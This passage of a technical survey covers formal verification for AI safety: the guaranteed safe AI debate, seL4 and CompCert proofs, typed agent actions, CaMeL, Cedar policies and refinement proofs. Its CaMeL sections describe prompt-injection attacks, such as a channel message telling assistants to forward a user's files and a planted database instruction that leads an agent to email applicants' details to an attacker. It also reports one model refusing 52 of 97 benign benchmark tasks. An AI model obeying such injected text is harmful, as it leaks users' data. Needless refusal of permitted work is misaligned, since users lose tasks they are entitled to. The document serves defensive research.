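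A claim about D may not hold for prompts from another source. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, though 95% confidence would take about three million miles without needing help. They also note that the rate could change if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Attackers are a worse problem, because they search for the prompts on which a model fails. A failure rate of one in a million on ordinary prompts is little evidence of how the model will perform on the prompts attackers find.

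### Honesty and harmlessness

*Honest* and *harmless* have no accepted formal definitions. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used them, along with *helpful*, as criteria for a good AI assistant because they are simple and memorable, but it also calls them "subtle and ambiguous".

A definition of honesty might require that an AI system never asserts what it believes to be false. This would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out about a similar rule for harmful advice. If the rule were instead that the system never asserts anything false, the specification would have to contain the truth about every subject that might come up, and an honest mistake would violate it.

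Philosophers have tried for decades to define harm, and one quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) calls the existing attempts "a mess". The paper proposes a formal definition based on causation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contrasts this approach with a counterfactual one, on which a decision harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The two approaches can give different answers when, for example, an agent deletes a user's only copy of a file one second before a faulty disk would have destroyed it. The agent did no harm on the counterfactual definition, because the user would have been no better off without the deletion, but it may have done harm on a causal definition, because it caused the loss.

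Either definition can be made precise, given a mathematical model of what causes what. A proof would then show that the system avoids harm under the chosen definition and model. It would not give people who disagree with the definition a reason to accept that the system is harmless.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out an ambitious three-part programme for proving claims about an AI system's effects. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure. For aircraft collision avoidance, the world model might contain the equations of flight and limits on what the other aircraft can do. The specification might require the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart.

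Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for world models starts at the bottom with no explicit model, followed by a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

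The scale for specifications runs from no specification to a complete description of everything humans might want in every context. The payment rule belongs about halfway up, among hand-written rules for limited properties. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the upper levels are hard. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. One could measure something simpler that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system optimised against that measure may find harmful advice that the measure rates as harmless.

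They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system when its components are hard to specify. For instance, we can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. They also argue that AI can help by proposing specifications and by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

### The dispute over world models

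The software engineer Andrew Dickson objects that a proof of this kind applies to a simplified model, not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes an example from Dickson about the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the lander's code would not make it fail, but no proof covered the physical landing or a defective transistor. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong.

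Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and that may be enough to prove that nothing overheats. The model must allow for everything that could really happen. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

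This is a good reply where people understand a system well enough to know that they have left nothing out. It is weaker for biology, which is one of Ammann's own examples. Dickson argued that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that it is enough to model how each of the virus's proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of a human cell, and check whether any of them could get the virus inside. But influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell's surface, so a model that included only proteins could lead people to conclude that influenza is harmless. Biologists know about this sugar and would include it, but it would be hard to show that the model omits no other route into the cell.

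People are harder still to model. In a reply to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model could let people do anything, as the seL4 proof does with programs, but then almost no claim about an AI system that talks to people could be proved. Ammann accepts that Guaranteed Safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for tasks such as running electrical grids and supply chains.

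Proponents also want to allow for errors in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.1%, it is only 37% after 1,000 steps. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value of ε, which the proof can't provide.

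Ammann therefore recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations depart from the model. The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to keep checking it, although a critic in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objected that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Monitoring helps only if it reveals the error in time for the backup to work. That is plausible for a power grid that drifts slowly out of range, but much less so for a message that has already persuaded someone.

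A world model could also be learned and corrected during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) notes that current methods for verifying agents as they learn often require an accurate model in advance, which isn't available in open-ended settings. Delgrange proposes that agents keep track of where their model is reliable. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, although forklifts sometimes use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until the robot has enough data. This is a research agenda, and Delgrange doesn't claim to have a working system.

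Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it helps anyone who has to judge a safety claim. The second is that AI systems dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would themselves need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow so easily, because a plan succeeds if the predictions along one path are right, while a safety proof has to cover every path the system might take. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't inspect.

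The objections are more serious for some claims than for others. For the payment rule, the world model only has to describe how the payment software responds to requests, and engineers can read that software's code. Proving that an aircraft will avoid collisions requires a model of flight, which is well understood, and assumptions about other pilots, which are less certain. No adequate model exists for proving that an AI system never manipulates anyone.

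### Whether every specification of harm is incomplete

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible, and not merely difficult, whenever harm is defined outside the specification. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) states the result as an inequality. Let O be the truth about what is harmful and I the AI system's specification. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once one knows the specification. Young's claim is that

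I(O; I) < H(O) whenever H(O) > 0

By definition, however, I(O; I) equals H(O) minus the uncertainty about O that remains once one knows I, so the inequality holds exactly when some uncertainty remains. Suppose that half of all actions are harmful, so that H(O) is one bit, and that a specification classifies every action correctly. Then I(O; I) is also one bit, and the inequality fails. Young excludes this case by assuming that harm is external to the specification and that the specification can't fully capture it. That assumption may well be true, but it is very close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

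Even if Young is right, an incomplete specification can be useful. A cap on payments prevents one kind of loss without defining harm, and seL4's integrity theorem is valuable although it omits most of what people mean by security. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative rules that are sufficient for safety but also forbid some harmless actions. Young's own proposal is to put physical limits on the speed, force and reach of robots, much as a circuit breaker cuts off excessive current whatever the software does. These limits are also specifications, and one such as a maximum speed is easy to state.

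### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

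The programme has since cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme spent the money instead on tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

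The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the specifications are much closer to seL4's than to a definition of harm. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams can apply for funding to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, under clearly stated assumptions about what attackers can do. The teams are to use AI for much of the proof work, and a separate team will attack each finished system. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Part of the programme therefore develops tools to help people check them, for example by showing surprising cases that a draft specification allows.

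## Restricting the system so that it can be proved

A system may be too hard to verify even with an exact specification. The developers of seL4 and CompCert dealt with this partly by avoiding some features of C, simplifying their designs and accepting slower code where this saved work in the proof. AI developers can similarly restrict an agent's actions, its plans or the network itself, but they usually lose more by doing so.

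### What seL4's programmers gave up

The seL4 team wrote the kernel in a subset of C. Their most far-reaching rule is that code may not take the address of a local variable. C programmers do this all the time, for example to get an extra result out of a function:

```
int size = 0;
measure(object, &size);
```

Here `&size` gives `measure` the address of `size`, so that it can write a result there. Once other code has a variable's address, any write through a pointer might change the variable, and the proof has to rule this out for every such write. If no code can have a local variable's address, the proof can treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory. *seL4* (Klein et al.) explains that the programmers mostly avoided passing addresses this way, and used pointers to global variables when they had to pass one.

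The subset also excludes calls through function pointers, where the program looks up which function to call while it runs. A proof about such a call must first establish which functions the pointer could refer to. The subset excludes `goto` too, along with `switch` statements in which one case runs on into the next. These let execution reach a line by routes that the code's structure doesn't show, and the proof must establish what is true on each route. The team could easily have lifted some of these restrictions, but the kernel didn't need the features.

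The rule for side effects is less strict. C does not fix the order of the calls in `f() + g()`, so the result can vary if both functions change the same variable. When an expression in seL4 contains more than one function call, the verification tools must prove that the functions have no side effects, and they do this automatically.

The kernel's design was restricted more than its programming language. The proof covers only one processor core, because a proof for two cores would have to hold for every order in which their steps could interleave, and two sequences of just ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. Interrupts cause a similar problem on a single core, since a device can interrupt between any two instructions. The kernel therefore runs with interrupts switched off. This does little harm during most kernel calls, which are short, but deleting an object can take almost arbitrarily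 long, so the programmers put a few interrupt points into such operations. If an interrupt is waiting at one of these points, the kernel leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation, re-establishing everything it relies on.

The team also moved some difficult work out of the kernel. Device drivers run as ordinary programs, except for the driver of a simple timer. A program outside the kernel manages how memory is shared out, and requests that the kernel turn regions of free memory into particular kinds of object. The proof has to show that the kernel carries out these requests safely, but not that the requests are sensible. Anyone who relies on the drivers or the memory manager must verify or trust them separately.

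The restrictions had little effect on speed, and seL4 performs about as well as other fast L4 kernels. They do make some changes laborious. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program, and less than a person-week to prove. A faster way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants used throughout the proof and took about a person-year to re-verify.

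### What CompCert left out

CompCert has to compile other people's programs, so its developers could not ban function pointers or taking the address of a local variable. Instead, the compiler finds the local variables whose address the program never takes and keeps them out of memory. This simplifies the proof for those variables in the same way as in seL4.

Clight, the version of C that the verified part of CompCert accepted in 2009, lacked several other features:

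| Missing from Clight in 2009 | Difficulty this avoided |
|---|---|
| Side effects inside expressions | The order of evaluation can change the result, so one program has several possible behaviours |
| `goto` | Clight defined the meaning of a statement from the meanings of its parts, but a jump can enter a part in the middle |
| `long long` (64-bit) integers | On a 32-bit processor, each operation becomes several instructions on pairs of registers |
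| Passing whole structures to functions | The compiler must copy blocks of memory, following rules that differ between processors |
| Functions with a variable number of arguments | The function's type doesn't determine which arguments arrive |

An unproved program removed side effects from expressions before the verified part began. The developers have since added support for everything in the table, in some cases by having the unproved front end rewrite the feature into simpler C.

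The main drawback is slower code. In 2009, on a small set of test programs for PowerPC, CompCert's code ran 7% slower than code from GCC at optimisation level 1, and 12% slower than at level 2. According to CompCert's current manual, its code for 64-bit ARM processors runs at about 90% of the speed of code from GCC 11 at level 1. This is still about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. CompCert doesn't yet optimise loops, so it does worse on programs with a lot of matrix arithmetic. Developers often use GCC at level 2 or 3, so many of them would lose more than 10% in speed by switching. That may be worthwhile for a flight computer, particularly if the alternative is to turn optimisation off and inspect the compiled code by hand.

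### Typed actions instead of a shell

An agent with shell access can run any program, and by Rice's theorem no checker can decide in general what a program will do. Checking is much easier if the agent can only take typed actions, which come from a fixed list and have arguments of defined kinds. For example, the amount in `send_payment(payee, amount)` is a number, so a rule can compare it with a limit of £1,000.

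Agents that operate a computer through its screen don't have such actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that `click(x, y)` could log a user in or delete data, depending on what is at that position. A rule about the numbers x and y would be useless.

Developers can also ensure that a language model produces only well-formed actions. The model generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Before each choice, the surrounding software sets to zero the probability of every piece that would break a given grammar, and rescales the other probabilities. After `send_payment("Acme", `, for instance, only the start of a number might be allowed. Any completed output is therefore well formed, whatever the network computes.

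A payment that fits the grammar can still go to the wrong person. If the grammar has no way to refuse or ask a question, the model must choose an action even when none is suitable. Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a strict format, although they sometimes did better at classification. Developers can probably avoid much of this decline by letting the model reason in free text first and constraining only the final action.

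The list of actions must also exclude any action that undoes the restriction. For example, an agent that can call `run_python(code)` can do almost anything it could do with a shell.

### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

Typed actions don't prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an agent reads. The agent may follow these instructions and choose well-formed but harmful actions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) restricts how outside text can influence which actions the agent chooses.

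CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter. The planner sees the user's request and writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, then executes the plan. Whenever the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no access to tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this example of a plan for telling Bob about a meeting:

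```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(
    f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Suppose an attacker posts a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward all the user's files. An ordinary agent would read the message and might obey it. In CaMeL, the planner never sees the message, and the quarantined model that reads it can only return an email address. No step in the plan forwards files, so the attack fails.

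The attacker could instead post a message claiming that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model might then return the attacker's address, and the unchanged plan would send the message there. To stop this, CaMeL records where every value came from, and a policy can require a recipient's address to come from a trusted source. Under that policy, the interpreter blocks the message because the address came from the channel. It also blocks the message when there is no attacker and the address is correct.

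The restricted language makes it possible to check a whole plan before running it. Nikolaou and colleagues translate plans into finite-state machines and automatically check them against rules about the order of actions. At each loop, the machine may repeat or move on, so the check covers any number of repetitions, but it also rejects some safe plans. They tested seven rules for an agent that responds to security alerts, such as a rule that it must confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it. Their tool caught all seven plans that broke a rule. A simplified version of CaMeL, which checks each action separately, caught only one, as they expected given the rules they chose.

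Tallam and Miller (2025) argue in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that even restricted Python is too complicated, because its exceptions and dynamic types make it hard to prove where information can flow. They recommend a smaller language with bounded loops and simple function calls. A smaller language alone would not stop every leak. If a plan fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, whoever runs the website can learn the number by counting the visits, even though the plan never sends it.

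CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database and returned the contents to a coordinating agent, which included a summary of them in its request to the third agent, which sends notifications. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers prevent this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

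They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never when the extra restriction was added. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them even without CaMeL. The case for CaMeL is that its protection against new instructions does not depend on whether a model recognises an attack.

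### Cedar and deliberately weak policy languages

CaMeL's policies are Python functions, so no algorithm can decide in general whether two of them permit the same actions. Cedar, a language for access rules developed at Amazon Web Services, is weak enough that a computer can answer such questions. The payment rule from the previous section might look like this in Cedar:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource)
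when { context.amount <= 1000 || context.approved };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. Under the rule above, it would therefore refuse a large payment if information about approval were missing, unless another policy permitted the payment. If the rule instead forbade large payments without approval, the same error would make Cedar ignore the ban. A validator can catch such mistakes in advance by checking policies against a description of the available data.

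The policy language Cedar has no general loops, and its policies cannot change anything. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) translate questions about policies into logical formulas that an automatic solver can decide. In one example, one rule lets all users create to-do lists and see the lists they own, and another stops interns from creating lists. When someone tries to combine the two into a single rule, the solver shows that the new version is not equivalent by finding a request that only the old rules allow, in which an intern asks to see their own lists. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average in their tests.

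Groups in Cedar can belong to other groups, but no group may contain itself, even indirectly. A formula that stated this for all groups would make the questions put to the solver undecidable, and the solver might never finish. Cutler and colleagues instead state it only for the finite set of users, groups and other items that the policies refer to, and prove that this is enough.

They also wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and used it to prove properties of the design. Customers use a separate version written in Rust. No proof shows that the two behave the same way, so the developers run both on large numbers of random inputs and compare the results. By 2024 this testing had found nearly two dozen bugs.

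Cedar's restrictions seem to be a minor limitation in its intended use. Cedar could express both of the example applications taken from a competing system, OpenFGA, and it made decisions about 30 times faster than OpenFGA. In December 2025 Amazon announced that customers could also use Cedar to control AI agents, with a gateway that checks each tool call against the policies. But Cedar evaluates one request at a time and can't add up a list of past payments. A daily limit on an agent's total spending therefore requires another program to calculate the total and supply it to Cedar, and Cedar's analysis does not show that the total is correct.

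### Networks with a property by construction

Restricting a network's design can guarantee a property whatever values training gives the parameters. For example, a lender might want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises. A network has this property, called monotonicity, if it has no negative weights and the output of each unit never falls as its input rises. A higher income then raises each layer's outputs or leaves them unchanged.

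This simple design also excludes some monotone functions. With ReLU units, the network can compute only convex functions, so the score can't rise quickly at low incomes and level off at high ones. Joseph Sill showed in 1998 that networks which combine weighted sums by taking maxima and minima can approximate any continuous monotone function. If the true relationship is monotone, such a network need not be less accurate than an ordinary one.

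Another approach limits how quickly the output can change. A function f is 1-Lipschitz if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ |x − x′| for all inputs x and x′

where the bars stand for ordinary distance. A network is 1-Lipschitz if none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, and developers can guarantee this by limiting the weights. Suppose such a network gives "cat" a score of 0.8 and every other label at most 0.2. A change of length d to the image can lower the first score by at most d and raise another by at most d, so the label stays the same for any change shorter than 0.3. This proves robustness near an image without any search through altered images.

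Imposing a Lipschitz bound on a network can greatly reduce its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Lipschitz-bounded networks published in 2023 labelled roughly 70 to 80% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 95%. The method also doesn't transfer easily to language models. Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that the standard form of attention, a central component of these models, has no Lipschitz bound if its inputs are unbounded.

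Developers can also leave the network unrestricted and correct its output, by replacing any unsafe output with the nearest safe one. Suppose a network chooses the speed v of a vehicle that can brake at a rate b, and the nearest obstacle is at a distance d. Ignoring reaction time, the vehicle can stop before the obstacle if

v² / 2b ≤ d

With b = 5 m/s² and d = 40 m, the highest safe speed is 20 m/s, so the last step reduces any higher speed to 20 m/s. The output then satisfies the formula even if the network is badly trained. But if the road is icy and b is only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 200 metres to stop from that speed. The corrected output may also be useless, because a vehicle that never moves also satisfies the formula.

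These methods work only for properties that developers can express as conditions on numbers, which leaves out honesty.

### How much a general agent loses

Published results for CaMeL give some idea of what restrictions cost an agent. Debenedetti and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Tallam and Miller quote an earlier figure of 67%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of undefended agents, but later tests found larger losses for many models. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the following completion rates on their multi-agent version, with no attacks:

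| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate instructions and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack, so its figures cover only the other 45. Most of the figures are uncertain by up to about ten percentage points. Still, the two strongest models clearly lost less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the loss may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

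These tests used no security policies, so the losses come only from the restrictions on planning and communication. Policies add to these losses. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on the original 97 tasks, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49 and blocked 26, although there was no attack. In the other 22, the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some tasks, an agent can tell that another step is needed only after it has read something. An ordinary agent can then add the step, but CaMeL can follow only the branches that the planner included in advance. In tests on industrial equipment, an agent that couldn't find the requested data sometimes returned data for a different machine or period, and the coordinating agent's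 plan continued with the wrong data.

The loss is greater when an agent controls a whole computer through its screen. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this setting and tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The planner had to prepare for pop-ups, unexpected windows and failed clicks that it couldn't see. Its plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran. They report that CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, CaMeL solved only 31 of the 109 tasks in that comparison (28%).

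The programs that run on seL4 need a small, fixed set of services, which the kernel can provide without function pointers or `goto`. People value a general agent because it can handle tasks that nobody listed in advance and change its approach when it learns something new, and a fixed plan prevents both. An agent that pays routine invoices needs only a few actions in a predictable order, so it would probably lose little under these restrictions. An agent that handles whatever arrives in someone's inbox would lose much more, because the emails often determine what it should do next.

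## Proving that the implementation follows the specification

The main proofs about seL4 and CompCert establish *refinement*, which means that a more abstract description allows everything the detailed system can do. These proofs usually go through the system one step at a time.

### State machines and forward simulation

A *state machine* has a set of states, including a starting state, and rules that give the possible results of each call in each state. Each result is an answer and a new state. The rules may allow several results for the same call, so a specification can leave choices open.

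Take an abstract machine A and a concrete machine C that accept the same calls. For a sequence of calls s, let answers(M, s) be the set of all sequences of answers that machine M could give. C refines A if

answers(C, s) ⊆ answers(A, s) for every s

Anyone who uses C then gets only answers that A allows. Every call must also return an answer, because otherwise a program that hung on every call would refine any specification.

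Checking this definition directly would take infinitely many checks, as de Roever and Engelhardt (2010) point out in *Simulation as a Proof Method for Data Refinement*. *Forward simulation* replaces them with one check for the start and one for each kind of call. It needs a relation R between the states of A and the states of C, which expresses what each concrete state stands for. Two conditions must hold:

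1. R relates the two starting states.
2. Whenever R relates a to c, and C can move from c to c′ while giving some answer, A can give the same answer while moving from a to some a′ that R relates to c′.

By induction, these conditions imply refinement. R relates the initial states of A and C, and on each call, A can return the same answer as C and reach a state that R relates to C's new state. A can therefore return all the same answers as C over a sequence of calls of any length.

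### A worked example

Suppose a program tracks which of 32 files an AI agent may open. The specification represents the permitted files as a set P, while the program uses an array of 32 bits, b[0] to b[31].

| Call | Specification | Program |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | P is empty | every bit is 0 |
| add(f) | put f into P | set b[f] to 1 |
| remove(f) | take f out of P, if it is there | set b[f] to 0 |
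| check(f) | answer "yes" if f is in P, otherwise "no" | answer "yes" if b[f] is 1, otherwise "no" |

The natural choice for R is

for every file g, g is in P exactly when b[g] = 1

At the start, P is empty and every bit is 0, so R holds. For each call, assume that R holds beforehand:

- **add(f).** Afterwards f is in P and b[f] is 1, so the two agree about f. For every other file, neither P nor the bit has changed, so they still agree. R holds again.
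- **remove(f).** Afterwards f is not in P and b[f] is 0. Nothing has changed for the other files, so R holds again.
- **check(f).** By R, f is in P exactly when b[f] is 1, so both machines give the same answer. Neither changes its state.

This completes the proof. It covers every sequence of calls, including strange ones such as removing a file that nobody ever added.

Suppose the programmer makes remove(f) flip the bit instead of setting it to 0. If f is in P, the flip changes b[f] from 1 to 0 and R still holds. If f is not in P, the specification leaves P unchanged, but the program changes b[f] from 0 to 1. R then fails, because the program treats f as permitted and the specification does not. Someone who withdraws permission for file 5 twice, to be safe, would give the agent access to it. A tester who only removes permitted files would miss this, but the proof must also cover removing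 a file that isn't in P. The proofs for add and check still succeed, so the failure also shows that the mistake is in remove.

One could instead keep the flip and change the specification so that callers may remove only files in P. The match would then succeed, but someone would have to prove that every caller obeys the new rule.

Most programs also need invariants. *Data Refinement in Isabelle/HOL*, by Haftmann, Krauss and colleagues, discusses sets that a program stores as lists. Suppose that remove(f) deletes the first occurrence of the file f from the list. The list 5, 5 represents the set {5}. After remove(5), the list still contains a 5, but the set in the specification is empty, so the two don't match. They do match if no file ever appears in the list twice. This condition is an invariant, and the proof must show that every operation preserves it. For example, add(f) must not add a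 file that is already in the list. In 1972, Tony Hoare proposed this combination of an invariant and a mapping from concrete to abstract values.

### Specifications that allow a choice

Suppose the specification has another call, pick(), which may return any file in P. The program searches from b[0] upwards and returns the first permitted file. If P is {3, 7}, the program always returns 3. The specification also allows 7, but the program still satisfies condition 2, which only requires the specification to be able to match what the program does.

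Forward simulation sometimes fails even though refinement holds. For example, a specification might say that draw() secretly chooses a lottery number and reveal() announces it, while the program does nothing on draw() and chooses the number only on reveal(). Nobody could tell the difference from outside. But after draw(), the specification is committed to one number and the program can still announce any of them, so no relation R works. A proof can handle this by reasoning backwards from the state after each step. *Data Refinement Refined* (He, Hoare and Sanders) proved that whenever one machine refines another, some combination of the forward and backward methods can prove it.

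### The two refinement proofs of seL4

Klein and colleagues proved refinement between three descriptions of the seL4 kernel. The abstract specification describes what each kernel call does. The executable specification, which they imported from the Haskell prototype, describes how the kernel does it. The third description is the C code.

For example, the kernel's record of which program passed access rights to which other program is a tree in the abstract specification and a two-way linked list in the executable one. The relation R must therefore connect each tree to the lists that represent it, as R above connects sets to bits. In the executable specification, the kernel also picks the next thread by searching queues, one for each priority level.

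To cover every kind of program, the state machines also include steps in which a program makes arbitrary changes to any memory it can access. These steps are the same in all three descriptions.

The team proved two theorems:

1. The executable specification refines the abstract specification.
2. The C code refines the executable specification.

Refinement is transitive, so if the executable specification allows everything the C code does, and the abstract specification allows everything the executable specification allows, then the abstract specification allows everything the C code does. Programmers translated the Haskell prototype into C by hand so that they could optimise it. Nobody has to trust their translation, because the second theorem is about the C code itself.

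### Where the work and the bugs were

The first of these theorems took almost three times as much effort as the second. *seL4* reports that 80% of the effort on the first went into establishing invariants, and the other 20% into matching the steps.

The scheduling queues duplicate information held in the thread states so that the kernel can find a ready thread without checking every thread, which would be slow. The search is correct only if the queues agree with the thread states. The proof must show that they agree whatever the kernel does, even in functions unrelated to scheduling, because a stray write through a pointer anywhere could damage a queue.

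Other invariants justify shortcuts in the code. Before the kernel reuses a piece of memory, it must check that nothing else refers to it. Searching the whole system would take too long, so the kernel compares a few nearby pointers instead. This would look like a bug without the invariants the team proved about the record of access rights, which together imply that the comparison gives the same answer as a full search.

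The two proofs also uncovered different kinds of mistakes. The first led to the changes in the two specifications described earlier, many of which corrected design errors that a perfect translation into C would have preserved. Some operations had a side effect partway through that broke an invariant. In other cases, the designers had assumed too much about what would be true while the kernel was running.

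The second proof uncovered 160 bugs in the C code. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update after the specification changed. Many could still have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. The team found no deeper errors in the algorithms at this stage, because the programmers had written the C code from a very precise specification.

Testing, static analysis and early use of the kernel found only 16 of the 160 bugs. This is strong evidence that the proof found bugs the team would otherwise have missed, but weaker evidence about testing in general, since a team without a proof to rely on would probably have tested more.

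### What it means for a compiler to preserve behaviour

The seL4 theorems are about one program, whereas CompCert's theorem has to cover every program that someone might compile. For each program, the source program S serves as the abstract machine and the compiled code C as the concrete one.

Write S ⇓ B if program S can have the observable behaviour B, which consists of its inputs and outputs and whether it stops. One might expect a correct compiler to satisfy

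S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B, for every B

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, rejects the requirement that compiled code have exactly the same behaviours as its source, because it would rule out correct compilers. For example, C allows the calls in `f() + g()` to run in either order, but the compiler has to choose one, so the compiled code can have fewer behaviours than the source. A compiler may also delete a division if the program never uses the result. If the divisor is zero, the source program performs an undefined operation and the compiled code does not.

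CompCert's theorem therefore requires only that C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B, and only if S never performs an undefined operation.

An even weaker requirement would be that the compiled code meets whatever specification the source program meets. If the specification is to print any prime number, the compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11 and still meet this requirement. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, notes that this requirement would permit more optimisations, but a change to the program's specification could then require a new proof about the compiler. CompCert's definition implies that the compiled code meets every specification of observable behaviour that the source meets, so one proof is enough.

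### Matching source code with compiled code

Leroy proved the theorem by showing that, for each step the source program takes, the compiled code can take matching steps. CompCert's developers call this forward simulation too, although it runs in the opposite direction to seL4's.

The proof is easier when it starts from the source program, because one step of a C program may become several instructions. Between those instructions, the compiled code can be in a state that corresponds to nothing in the source. A proof that started from the compiled code would have to deal with all these intermediate states.

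The method directly shows only that the compiled code *can* behave like the source. But compiled code is deterministic: it has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, so if it can behave like the source, it always does.

In the simplest proofs, one source step matches exactly one compiled step. Register allocation, the pass that decides which variables to keep in the processor's few registers, works like this. It still needs a carefully chosen relation between states. Consider:

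```
x = a + b;
y = 2 * x;
return y;
```

The program doesn't need x after the second line, so the compiler can put x and y in the same register. If R required every variable's value to be in its assigned register, it would not hold after the second line, because y would have overwritten x. CompCert's relation requires this only of variables whose current value the program might still use.

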